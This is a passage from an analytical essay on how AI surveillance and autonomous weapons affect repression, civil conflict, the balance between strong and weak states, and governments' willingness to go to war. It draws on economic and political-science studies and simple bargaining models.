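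The companies gained too. A firm that won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, a 49% increase. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, and the firm became three times as likely to start exporting. Firms that won contracts from other public bodies in the same places gained less, which suggests the police contract itself mattered. A likely reason is access to data. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people, more faces than most companies could collect themselves.

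This creates a cycle in which unrest leads to contracts, contracts improve the software, and better software helps suppress unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason China is stable. They count software products, not profits, so the study provides little evidence about how much richer the owners became. It provides stronger evidence about political inequality, because citizens with few other ways to influence their government became less able to protest.

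### Exported systems

Several of the same economists then studied who buys these systems abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports. Sellers in 36 countries supplied buyers in 136. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215.

Mature democracies made about 18 surveillance AI deals each on average, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Because mature democracies are richer and buy more of most technologies, Beraja and colleagues compared purchases of surveillance AI with those of other advanced products, such as robots and lasers. By that standard, autocracies and weak democracies bought slightly more surveillance AI than expected. The difference was much larger for Chinese sales, which favoured these governments by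 22 percentage points more in surveillance AI than in other advanced products. American sales showed no such difference.

The study's more telling finding is that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, with no sign of an increase beforehand. Mature democracies did not show this pattern, and protests did not lead any of these groups to buy more Chinese robots. The purchases also came as elections in the autocracies and weak democracies became less fair, but this finding is weaker because a president who intends to stay in power may both buy cameras and harass the opposition without either causing the other.

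The trade data include sellers in 36 countries, so if one government imposed an embargo, most buyers could probably go elsewhere, unless its companies were clearly better or offered finance that others did not. Typical prices were also similar, at $22.5 million for a Chinese contract and $21.5 million for others, though the study has prices for only about 5% of deals.

Uganda shows how a government can use such a purchase. Its police bought a camera network with face recognition from the Chinese company Huawei for $126 million. In November 2020 the arrest of Bobi Wine, an opposition candidate for president, set off protests in which at least 54 people died, many of them shot by security forces. The network did not prevent the protests or the shootings, but the police later said they had used the cameras to track down suspects.

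### Military equipment for American police

Since the 1990s the Pentagon has given American police forces billions of dollars' worth of surplus equipment, including rifles and armoured vehicles, under the 1033 programme. The programme is a useful comparison for AI because it also moved military technology into civilian policing, and because researchers at first thought it worked.

Two 2017 studies, Bove and Gavrilova's *Police Officer on the Frontline or a Soldier?* and *Peacekeeping Force* by Harris and co-authors, found that giving police surplus military equipment reduced crime. Comparing police forces directly could mislead, because forces with rising crime may ask for more equipment. Bove and Gavrilova reasonably relied instead on changes in US military spending, which alter the supply of surplus goods for reasons unrelated to crime in any one county. President Obama had restricted the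 programme in 2015, after heavily armed police confronted protesters in Ferguson, Missouri. When the Trump administration lifted the restrictions in 2017, it cited findings like these.

The weakness was in the records, because the Pentagon's public lists included only what each police force held on the day of publication, with the date it had received each item, and left out whatever it had already returned, passed on or thrown away. If a sheriff received ten rifles in 2008 and gave them back in 2011, a 2014 list would omit them, and researchers using that list to work out who held what in 2009 would put the county in the wrong group. Adding up equipment by county also hid which police force held it.

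Gunderson and co-authors' *Counterevidence of Crime-Reduction Effects* (2021) repeated the analysis with better data and no longer found a fall in crime. Lowande's *Police Demilitarization and Violent Crime* (2021) used 3.8 million archived inventory records and found that the earlier studies had missed most of the changes in what police forces held. It also found that the several hundred departments forced to return equipment under Obama's order had no detectable rise in violent crime or in danger to officers, compared with departments that kept similar items.

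This doesn't prove that military equipment never helps, because the order covered only some items and departments could keep many of their armoured vehicles. It also doesn't prove that the equipment makes police more violent. Delehanty and co-authors (2017) found that police killed more civilians where they had received more equipment, but this result is open to the same doubt because it relies on the same kind of records.

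The finding about crime applies only weakly to AI, because face recognition gives police information, which may well do more to solve crimes than the force an armoured car adds. The lesson about records applies much better. A police force can start or cancel a software subscription without leaving any public trace, whereas a rifle at least appears on a list. Outsiders still don't know under which contract ICE obtained ELITE. Early claims that police AI reduces crime, or increases abuse, deserve suspicion until researchers can establish who had which system and when.

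### Inequality between groups and civil war

Surveillance rarely affects everyone equally, and whether it raises the risk of conflict depends partly on whom it affects. Income inequality between individuals is a poor predictor of civil war, and Fearon and Laitin's *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003) found no clear link between the two across countries. Inequality between ethnic groups is more likely to lead to war, because members of a group can recognise a shared grievance and already have networks through which to organise.

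Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch tested this in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011). They placed maps of where ethnic groups live over estimates of local economic output, and calculated for each group:

inequality = [log(*g*/*G*)]²

Here *g* is the group's output per person and *G* is the average for the country. Because the logarithm is squared, a group with half the average and a group with twice the average both score 0.48, while a group with a quarter of the average scores 1.92. In the study, which covered conflicts from 1991 to 2005, groups much poorer or richer than average were more likely to fight the government, and so were groups shut out of political power. Poor groups may rebel over unfair treatment, and rich groups may rebel because they resent paying for everyone else.

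The economic estimates are for areas roughly 100 kilometres across, so they work badly for groups that live side by side in the same cities. Still, the finding about political exclusion agrees with a longer study by Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010), which covered 1946 to 2005 and found the highest risk among groups that had recently lost power.

An AI-driven deal could therefore raise the risk of civil war if it helps a government exclude a group, for example by flagging its members for arrest or keeping them out of certain jobs. But no study has yet traced this whole chain from a surveillance contract to a war. Surveillance also makes it harder to organise a rebellion, and most of the groups in these studies faced governments that could not watch them closely. Fearon and Laitin attribute civil wars largely to weak states that can't find rebels. If they are right, surveillance could give a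 group more reason to fight while making it less able to.

### Whether repression deters rebellion

Research on repression does not settle which of these effects is stronger. Davenport's review *State Repression and Political Order* (2007) found that repression sometimes reduced dissent, sometimes increased it and sometimes had no effect.

Part of the explanation is probably how accurately a government chooses its victims. Repression deters a person from joining a rebellion by roughly

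(*r* − *q*) × *L*

where *r* is the chance of punishment for those who join, *q* is the chance for those who stay at home, and *L* is how bad the punishment is. If soldiers punish 30% of rebels and 20% of bystanders, staying at home gives little protection, and a bystander may decide that the rebels offer more. If better information raises *r* to 50% and cuts *q* to 2%, the gap grows from 10 points to 48. Kalyvas makes a similar argument in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), that indiscriminate violence usually backfires because obedience doesn't keep people safe.

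Evidence from the Vietnam War, in which the US military used an early form of decision-support system, supports this view. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score, which influenced where American aircraft bombed. Dell and Querubin's *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018) compared almost identical hamlets on opposite sides of a rounding threshold and found that bombing increased communist activity in the hamlets it hit. Lyall (2009) found the opposite in Chechnya, where insurgent attacks fell by 24% in villages that Russian artillery had shelled, compared with similar villages that it had not. Indiscriminate force can evidently reduce insurgent attacks in some places, at least for a while.

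AI surveillance could make repression a better deterrent by helping the state identify whom to punish. This depends on accuracy. Even a low error rate can produce many false matches when faces are scanned en masse, so a careless government would probably punish many bystanders. It also depends on the government wanting to spare bystanders, and a government that sees a whole ethnic group as its enemy may not want to.

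Even effective repression may only postpone opposition. *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Rozenas and Zhukov, 2019) followed Ukrainian communities for eight decades after the famine that Stalin's policies caused in 1932–34. The worst-hit communities were more loyal to Moscow than others while it could still punish them, but more hostile once that threat receded. *Now Out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) explains that rulers tend to miss such opposition because people who fear punishment hide their opinions, so neither the government nor their neighbours know how many would join a revolt. Heavier surveillance gives people more reason to hide what they think, although it may also uncover some of it.

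Pent-up opposition doesn't have to end in war. The Stasi watched East Germans more closely than almost any other police force had watched a population. The government still fell in 1989, with almost no bloodshed because its security forces did not open fire.

### Fewer protests, more repression

Unrest can fall without violence falling. The Chinese data, which come from GDELT, count protests, demands and threats, but not arrests or violence by the state. The count goes down if officials settle people's complaints, but also if police arrest the organisers the night before a protest. Settling complaints would be an improvement, but arresting organisers might not be, since a state's violence against its own people is also violent conflict.

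Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials do more of the second. Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) compared counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance. Arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, while the provision of public services fell. Xu argues that a government that can't identify its opponents has to keep the whole population reasonably content, but one that knows who they are can arrest them and save the money. If so, surveillance harms ordinary people beyond the loss of privacy, because it removes one of the reasons an autocrat has to spend money on them.

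Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, is the extreme case. After a series of deadly attacks by Uyghur militants in 2013 and 2014, the authorities built a system that combined checkpoints, cameras, phone inspections and personal records, and flagged people for investigation. According to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps. The Chinese government points out that the attacks stopped, which appears to be true. In the same years it detained perhaps a million people, and in 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. Researchers who counted only protests or terrorist attacks would miss these detentions and judge the system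 a success.

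## Strong and weak states

Some analysts expect military AI to widen inequality between states, because a few countries have the advanced chips, the leading models and the data from recent wars. Others expect it to narrow the gap, because drones are cheap and rivals soon copy the best models or release similar ones for free. The two groups are often talking about different technologies. Most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000 each, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The computing needed to train a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026).

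### Who has the chips and the models

Computing power is very unevenly spread. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing clusters, of whose total capacity the United States had roughly 75% and China 15%. The data end in early 2025, cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and probably understate China's share, because Chinese operators disclose less. Even so, the rest of the world clearly has little.

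An army can rent computing power or a model from abroad, but it can lose access at short notice. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions.

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Elbaum cites Stanford University's *AI Index*, which found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in 2026. Arena ranks chatbots by which answers users prefer, so its rankings are weak evidence of how well a model would plan a military operation. Still, the best openly released models are Chinese, and they are only some months behind the best American models.

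Elbaum attributes much of the narrowing to distillation, in which developers train a cheaper "student" model to imitate the answers of a better "teacher". They need only those answers, so they can copy a model whose inner workings are secret. Elbaum's example is a 2023 Stanford experiment that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train the original. The $600 understates the cost of copying, because the Stanford team started from a model that Meta had already trained and paid only for the last step.

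Running a model costs far less than training one. A model with 2 trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 2,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so 15 of them could hold the model, for well under $1 million. Serving thousands of users would take many more chips, but even a poor country's defence ministry could afford a small system that no foreign company can switch off.

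Combat data are also scarce, but the richest countries don't necessarily have the most. A Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected about 2 million hours of drone video by late 2024, according to its founder. The manager of Project Linchpin, which supplies AI to US Army programmes, said that year that the Army's data were scattered and unlabelled. Steckler reports that the US Navy keeps only a tiny percentage of what its warships record. Copying a chatbot by distillation would not supply such data, so a country that has recently fought a drone war has something valuable to trade.

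### What the export controls would do

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals the capacity of about 760 H200s, a small fraction of what a leading developer uses, and data centres that work as one network count together.

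The rule also affects countries that are not rivals of the United States. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that the chips could end up in China, but exempts qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States. This makes it easier for an American company to bring chips to a data centre in Brazil than for a Brazilian company to buy them. A policy about China can therefore widen the gap between the United States and middle-income countries fairly directly.

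American policy has moved in more than one direction. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives the conditions). The November rule also scrapped most of a 2025 plan for worldwide licensing, including controls on the files that contain a trained model.

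Chip controls probably work better against data centres than against drones. A smuggler has to move thousands of chips to supply a large data centre, but only one small chip per drone. Steckler notes that Russian drones have carried Nvidia's Jetson processors, which Russia gets through grey-market dealers. Elbaum argues that distillation also weakens the controls, because a distilled copy of a model takes less computing to make. But an army still needs chips to run the copy, so the controls can limit how widely it uses AI even if they don't stop it from getting a good model.

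China proposed its own controls on AI exports on 16 October 2026. According to PBS News, the draft would ban exports of AI agents designed for national defence and of the core technology in models trained on sensitive national data. It could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use restricted models through websites and apps, but companies might need permission to install them on servers abroad.

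That distinction matters to an army because a ministry that sends its questions to a website in China reveals its plans to a Chinese company, while one that runs the model on its own servers does not. The draft would not end open release, and ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered to release models openly for use overseas. No government can recall files that people have already downloaded. But if China adopts the draft and applies it strictly, the free models available to smaller states may fall further behind the best ones. The argument that AI narrows the gap between strong and weak states therefore depends partly on what the Chinese government decides.

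### How drones have spread

Drones have spread much faster than computing power. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, counted 40 states using drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018. Over the same period, the number of non-state groups that had carried out a drone attack rose from six to 91. A group is counted after a single attack, so the second figure shows how easy drones are to get but doesn't measure how much power they give.

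Recorded drone strikes rose almost twelvefold, from 421 to 4,957 a year, but the deaths they caused rose only about 2.7-fold, to just over 3,000. Average deaths per strike fell from about 2.7 to 0.6, perhaps because more attackers used small drones. Drone strikes caused just under 2% of battle deaths in 2023. The data include fewer than 400 drone deaths in Ukraine, which is almost certainly too low because nobody records the cause of every death at the front. The data also predate the huge growth in Ukrainian and Russian drone production since 2024.

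The most advanced drones have spread less evenly. *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) found that countries facing terrorism or territorial disputes were more likely to seek drones, but that a state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it got the most sophisticated ones. This supports the view that advanced weapons favour states that are already strong.

A new exporter can change which states obtain a weapon. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann studied the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 in *Who's prone to drone?* (2022). Democracies and non-democracies were about equally likely to obtain them until 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies became significantly more likely to do so. The researchers attribute this change to China's arrival as a seller. The same could happen with military AI if a capable exporter sells to governments that others refuse. They also found that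 states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones, so some purchases may add more to a government's prestige than to its strength.

Cheap drones can also make their users dependent on China. Chinese companies make more than 80% of the world's commercial drones, and both Russia and Ukraine build military ones with Chinese parts. Rebels in Myanmar have used drones made from parts ordered from China to fight a far better equipped army. If China cut off these parts, many weaker states and groups would lose much of what they had gained from drones, while a rich country could eventually build its own factories to make them.

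### Hurting a stronger state and defeating it

A weak state that can damage a strong one's ships and refineries may still be unable to destroy its army or retake land from it. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara et al., 2022), which examines recent wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, argues that drones are vulnerable to air defences and electronic jamming, and work well only with support from other forces. An army also needs skill to hide from the enemy while finding its targets, and weaker armies often lack that skill. Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020 made drones famous, but Azerbaijan was richer, its military budget was more than three times as large, and Armenia's air defences were old.

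Later writers have questioned how far this applies to small drones. Horowitz argues in *Battles of Precise Mass* (2024) that armies can now field accurate weapons so cheaply that they can afford to lose most of them. Kunertova (2023) takes a middle position, arguing that the effect of drones depends on the kind of war. These replies seem partly right. Calcara and co-authors dealt mainly with larger drones that are meant to return to base, so losing one is serious, whereas a $500 drone that explodes on its target is used only once, like a shell.

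The war in Ukraine offers evidence for both sides of the debate. Early in the war, Ukraine's Turkish-made TB2 drones destroyed Russian vehicles, but they became much less useful once Russia had organised its air defences, as Calcara and co-authors would predict. Ukraine then turned to huge numbers of small drones. Although it had almost no navy, it also used explosive boats and missiles to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea.

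AI has made Ukraine's drones more effective. Steckler cites a 2025 study that found AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need about 125 to 143 drones to get 100 to their targets, instead of 500 to 1,000. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each, so a poor army can afford them. But the strikes are still not very precise, and the drones still need human pilots.

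But Russia builds millions of drones too, and can copy whatever works. At the end of 2025 it still occupied about a fifth of Ukraine. Drones have helped Ukraine avoid defeat, which is a great deal for a weaker state, but they haven't enabled it to drive out the Russian army. Ukraine also has help that few weak states could count on, including Western money, satellite links and intelligence. It could do little when the United States stopped sharing intelligence for about a week in March 2025.

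The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, are weaker still. After November 2023 they attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea with drones and missiles, and sank four. Traffic through the Suez Canal fell by more than half. American warships sometimes fired missiles costing about $2 million each at drones that cost perhaps $20,000 each. The United States can afford this, but it can't quickly replace the missiles.

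A weaker force can sometimes get a stronger state to stop fighting by hurting it, if that state has little at stake and can withdraw once the war no longer seems worth fighting. Years of Houthi missile and drone attacks helped to persuade Saudi Arabia to accept a truce in 2022. In spring 2025 the United States bombed the Houthis for seven weeks, then accepted a deal in which they agreed to stop attacking American ships, although they had not hit an American warship and had no means of defeating the US Navy. They did not agree to stop attacking Israel, and they sank two more merchant ships that July. This strategy is much less likely to work against a neighbour that wants to conquer the weaker side's country.

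The Red Sea attacks are better evidence about cheap weapons than about AI. Most Houthi drones appear to fly to coordinates that a person chose beforehand. Missiles and explosive boats also did much of the worst damage, and many of the weapons or their parts came from Iran. But the attacks suggest what might happen if AI makes such weapons more accurate at little extra cost. Scharre (2026) argues that this is already happening, and that drones and AI let small states and armed groups "punch above their weight".

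### Strength that creates a weakness

Relying on AI also gives a strong army a new weakness. In *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions* (2019), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider argues that an army that becomes more capable by relying on a scarce resource gives its enemies a reason to attack that resource. For modern armies, the resource is digital data and the networks that carry it.

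Suppose an army has a fighting strength of 100 with its old methods and 150 with an AI system that runs on a single network. An enemy that destroys the network reduces the army's strength by 50. After ten years, the staff have forgotten the old methods, and without the network the army's strength would fall to 60. The same attack now reduces it by 90, although the army is no stronger with the network than it was before. The enemy's temptation to attack first therefore grows as the army becomes more dependent on the network. Schneider argues that the stronger side may also be tempted to attack first, since it has reason to use its advantage before an enemy can take it away.

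China appears to be preparing for such attacks. Steckler cites reports that it trains soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data, exploiting flaws in its algorithms and striking its data infrastructure. Some methods are much cheaper. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

Weaker armies can have the same problem. In July 2025 the satellite network Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukraine's drone commander said it went down along the whole front. An army can reduce the danger by spreading its computers across many sites and practising without them. It could also run smaller models on the drones themselves, so that the drones keep working if the network fails. These measures cost money and reduce performance somewhat, so the paradox is strongest where a government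 buys the most efficient system and neglects the backup.

### Why even rich armies adopt AI slowly

An army with a large budget may still be unable to use what it buys. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, identifies eight kinds of obstacle in the American military: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. The study concentrates on autonomous drones, which are among the hardest systems to adopt, so it probably overstates the difficulty of adopting software.

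The Pentagon's Replicator programme faced several of these obstacles. It began in 2023 and was meant to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by August 2025. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each and had performed poorly against Russian jamming. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' money and existing contract procedures. A committee from the services chose the drones, and some of its members may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well.

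American industry also has trouble making cheap drones. US law limits Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer told CNN that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive". This is partly because American factory workers earn about ten times as much as comparable workers in Ukraine.

Troops may not use a new system even after they receive it. The US Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather the helicopters could handle. Some units left the drones at home when they went to war. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis, the captain of an American warship delayed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

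Ukraine has cut the time it takes to test and approve a new drone from one or two years to as little as two weeks. It can accept more failures because its drones are cheap and it is fighting for survival. Faster approval gives a poorer country at war an advantage over a rich one at peace, but not over a rich one that also feels threatened. Most weak states are not fighting for survival, and their armies are also bureaucratic, with less money and fewer engineers than those of rich states.

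The United States has moved faster with software. An official told Wired that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude to the Maven system raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Few other countries could do this, which is good evidence that AI widens the gap in destructive power. Steckler adds that the strikes did not bring strategic success, so a large lead in targeting doesn't necessarily let a strong state impose its will on a weaker one.

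A war with a major power would remove many of the obstacles that slow the United States, because Congress would provide the money and commanders would accept more risk. Building new factories and securing parts would take longer. An enemy that judged the United States by the few hundred drones Replicator had delivered by 2025 could therefore estimate its strength correctly for the first months of a war but badly underestimate it for the second year.

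## Using force without risking one's own soldiers

Governments usually lose support at home when their soldiers die, and fear of this may keep them out of some wars. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that autonomous weapons will weaken this restraint. If machines do the attacking, fewer of the attacker's soldiers die, so leaders would face less anger at home and start wars they would otherwise have avoided.

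If autonomous weapons made wars more frequent, total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. Suppose ten wars a decade kill 10,000 people each, and autonomous weapons cut the toll to 6,000 per war. If the number of wars rises to 15, total deaths fall from 100,000 to 90,000. If it rises to 20, total deaths rise to 120,000.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do, although they expect many of these weapons to fall short. Their argument depends on the attacker losing fewer soldiers, so it holds even if the weapons are accurate. More capable weapons would make the problem worse because they could replace more soldiers.

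They expect the effect to vary with the opponent. Between states of similar strength, they predict more small clashes, any of which could grow into a larger war. When a strong state attacks a weak one, they predict less protest at home against wars of aggression. A weak state that can't kill the attacker's soldiers may turn to terrorism or assassination instead, which moves some of the danger from the attacker's soldiers to its civilians. That would restore some of the political risk of going to war, but voters might not foresee these attacks when the war begins.

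Their main remedy is for armies to keep many people on the battlefield alongside the machines. This follows from their argument, but a government would have to expose its soldiers to danger partly to make itself think harder about going to war. Few armies would accept that if they had a machine that could do the job.

The argument also assumes that machines keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger. They already do in air strikes and surveillance flights, but not in the conquest of land, where Russia and Ukraine have suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties despite using drones. For now, the argument fits limited attacks much better than invasions. It also fits democracies better than dictatorships, since Russia's government has accepted enormous losses without having to face a free election.

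### Why cheaper war doesn't always mean more war

When one government becomes able to fight a war with smaller losses, it and its rival can both see this and adjust their demands without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, sets out the standard model of this bargaining. War destroys lives and money, so there is usually some way to divide what is in dispute that both sides prefer to fighting. These divisions make up the bargaining range.

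Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 20 from the fighting itself. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 from a war, so it will accept any share of at least 40. B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20, so it will let A have up to 80. Any split that gives A between 40 and 80 is better for both than war.

If autonomous weapons cut A's cost to 5, A can expect 55 from fighting, and the range shrinks to 55–80. A can demand more, but peace is still possible. If the two sides always settled in the middle of the range, A's share would rise from 60 to 67.5, so autonomous weapons can increase inequality between states even when nobody uses them.

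The danger comes when the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A thinks its chance is 0.8 while B thinks A's chance is 0.6, and a war would cost each side only 5. A now wants at least 75, B will give at most 65, and no settlement exists. The same disagreement would have been harmless when war was expensive:

| Cost of war to A and to B | What they believe about A's chance | Least A accepts | Most B gives | Room for a deal |
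|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | Both say 0.6 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 and 20 | Both say 0.6 | 55 | 80 | 25 |
| 5 and 5 | Both say 0.6 | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| 20 and 20 | A says 0.8, B says 0.6 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 5 and 20 | A says 0.8, B says 0.6 | 75 | 80 | 5 |
| 5 and 5 | A says 0.8, B says 0.6 | 75 | 65 | None |

In general, a settlement exists only if

(*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ) × *V* ≤ *c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ

where *V* is the value of what they dispute, *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are A's and B's estimates of the chance that A would win, and *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ are the costs of war to each side. With costs of 20 each, A and B can disagree by 40 percentage points about A's chances and still make peace. With costs of 5 each, they can disagree by only 10. Cheap war leaves less room for error.

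AI may also make errors more likely, because software is harder to observe than tanks or ships, and a government that reveals its best software may help its rival defeat it. In the model, war can also start for other reasons, such as fear that the balance of power is about to shift.

In the formula, the risk of war depends on the total cost to both sides. Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) explains that armed drones lower the cost of war to their owner, whereas nuclear weapons may have kept the peace by raising it enormously. It adds that accurate weapons can also do more damage to the enemy. If A's cost falls from 20 to 5 while B's rises from 20 to 35, the range moves from 40–80 to 55–95 but stays the same width. A gets a better deal, and the risk of war does not change.

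The effect also depends on who buys the weapons. If B is the defender and its cost falls to 5 while A's stays at 20, the range becomes 40–65, so A has to settle for less. This is the strongest argument for selling autonomous weapons to a threatened state, although the range is still narrower than before.

The figure of 5 for losses from war is invented, and probably too low for a war between major powers, which would wreck factories, trade and perhaps cities whether or not soldiers did the fighting. Autonomous weapons reduce total losses most when the attacker expects little damage beyond the loss of its own troops, as in a strike on a weak opponent.

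### Whether drones make people readier to use force

Armed forces have used remotely piloted drones long enough for researchers to test part of the argument, mostly by asking people about hypothetical crises. The results differ between voters and soldiers.

Polls suggest that voters prefer drones. Walsh and Schulzke cite a June 2014 survey in which 56% of Americans favoured drone strikes on Islamic State, while 43% favoured strikes by crewed aircraft. They then ran an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans compared pairs of planned attacks that varied at random in weapon, target, goal, chance of success, risk to civilians and the opinion of other countries. Respondents preferred drones to ground troops, but they were almost as willing to support crewed aircraft as drones. The choice of weapon also mattered less to them than the chance of success.

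The lack of a clear difference between drones and crewed aircraft matters because air power had already removed most of the risk to the attacker in some wars. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat. If voters already see air strikes as fairly safe, removing the pilot will change few minds. Machines that could replace ground troops would have a larger effect.

Walsh and Schulzke also tested for moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. They examined whether people would support an unnecessary attack more readily if drones carried it out. Support fell when peaceful alternatives were available, and it fell by about as much for drones as for aircraft or troops.

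Even the preference for drones over troops may not be real. People who read that a government plans to send drones may guess that the mission is too dangerous for soldiers, so their answers may reflect the kind of conflict as well as the weapon. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020), which shares a researcher with the earlier study, repeated the test but told respondents that the weather had determined which forces to use. Across three experiments, support for drones and ground troops no longer differed.

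Military officers responded much more strongly. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist who once served in a US Air Force unit that analysed drone footage, asked 78 officers about a plan to destroy a hostile state's chemical weapons plant. In every version, the enemy had a 50% chance of attacking the American force, and the mission had a moderate chance of success. Only the kind of force varied. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, compares their answers with those of two groups of American civilians:

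| Respondents | Question | Ground troops | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 officers | Would you launch the attack? | 8% yes | 31% yes | 63% yes |
| 303 civilians | Should the US launch it? | 61% yes | 52% yes | 57% yes |
| 1,609 civilians, low chance of success | Do you approve? | 16% yes | 20% yes | 40% yes |
| 1,609 civilians, high chance of success | Do you approve? | 53% yes | 61% yes | 77% yes |

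Each group had only about 26 officers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 8% and 63% is too large to be due to chance. Among the officers who considered drones, a third mentioned the low risk to American forces, but more than a third still refused to launch the attack, some because they doubted that drones could destroy the plant.

The smaller group of civilians showed no significant preference for drones. The larger group did, but the chance of success mattered more to them. Raising it from low to high increased approval of a drone attack by 37 percentage points, while using drones in place of troops increased approval by about 24. Civilians also preferred a ground attack that would probably succeed to a drone attack that would probably fail. Autonomous weapons might make an attack both more likely to succeed and safer for the attacker, so they could affect support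 in both ways.

The difference between officers and voters suggests that drones influence the planning of force more than public demand for it. This still matters because military planners draw up the options a president sees. If they offer a drone strike where they would once have advised doing nothing, the president has one more opportunity to use force.

It is harder to show that drones lead to extra missions rather than replace crewed aircraft on missions that would have been flown anyway. In one exercise, Lin-Greenberg asked seven teams with military experience to choose an aircraft for a surveillance flight near a hostile border. Six chose a drone, and one sent a drone and a crewed aircraft together. But the teams had to send an aircraft, so their choices show only which type they preferred.

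Iran's behaviour is more suggestive. Before expanding its drone fleet, Iran rarely violated Pakistan's airspace, despite having hundreds of crewed aircraft. It then sent drones across the border several times in 2017, and Pakistan shot one down that June. Iran's reasons are unknown, and relations between the two countries may have changed over the same period.

The American campaign in Pakistan is larger and better documented. Walsh and Schulzke cite estimates of about 421 drone strikes from 2004 onwards, which killed between 2,476 and 3,989 people. The United States was not officially at war there. Without drones, it might have used another weapon, as it did when it fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan in 1998, but it probably would not have sent pilots or troops into Pakistan hundreds of times. Drones therefore very likely increased the number of attacks.

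The casualty argument is weaker for large wars. More than 70% of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, even though it required ground troops. When the public sees a threat as serious enough, fear of casualties does not prevent a war from starting.

### What happens after a drone is lost

Drones can make governments quicker to use force, but they may also make them slower to retaliate. Lin-Greenberg calls this second effect "remote-controlled restraint". When an enemy shoots down a drone, no crew member is killed or captured, so leaders have less reason to take revenge. The government that lost the drone may also be able to deny owning it.

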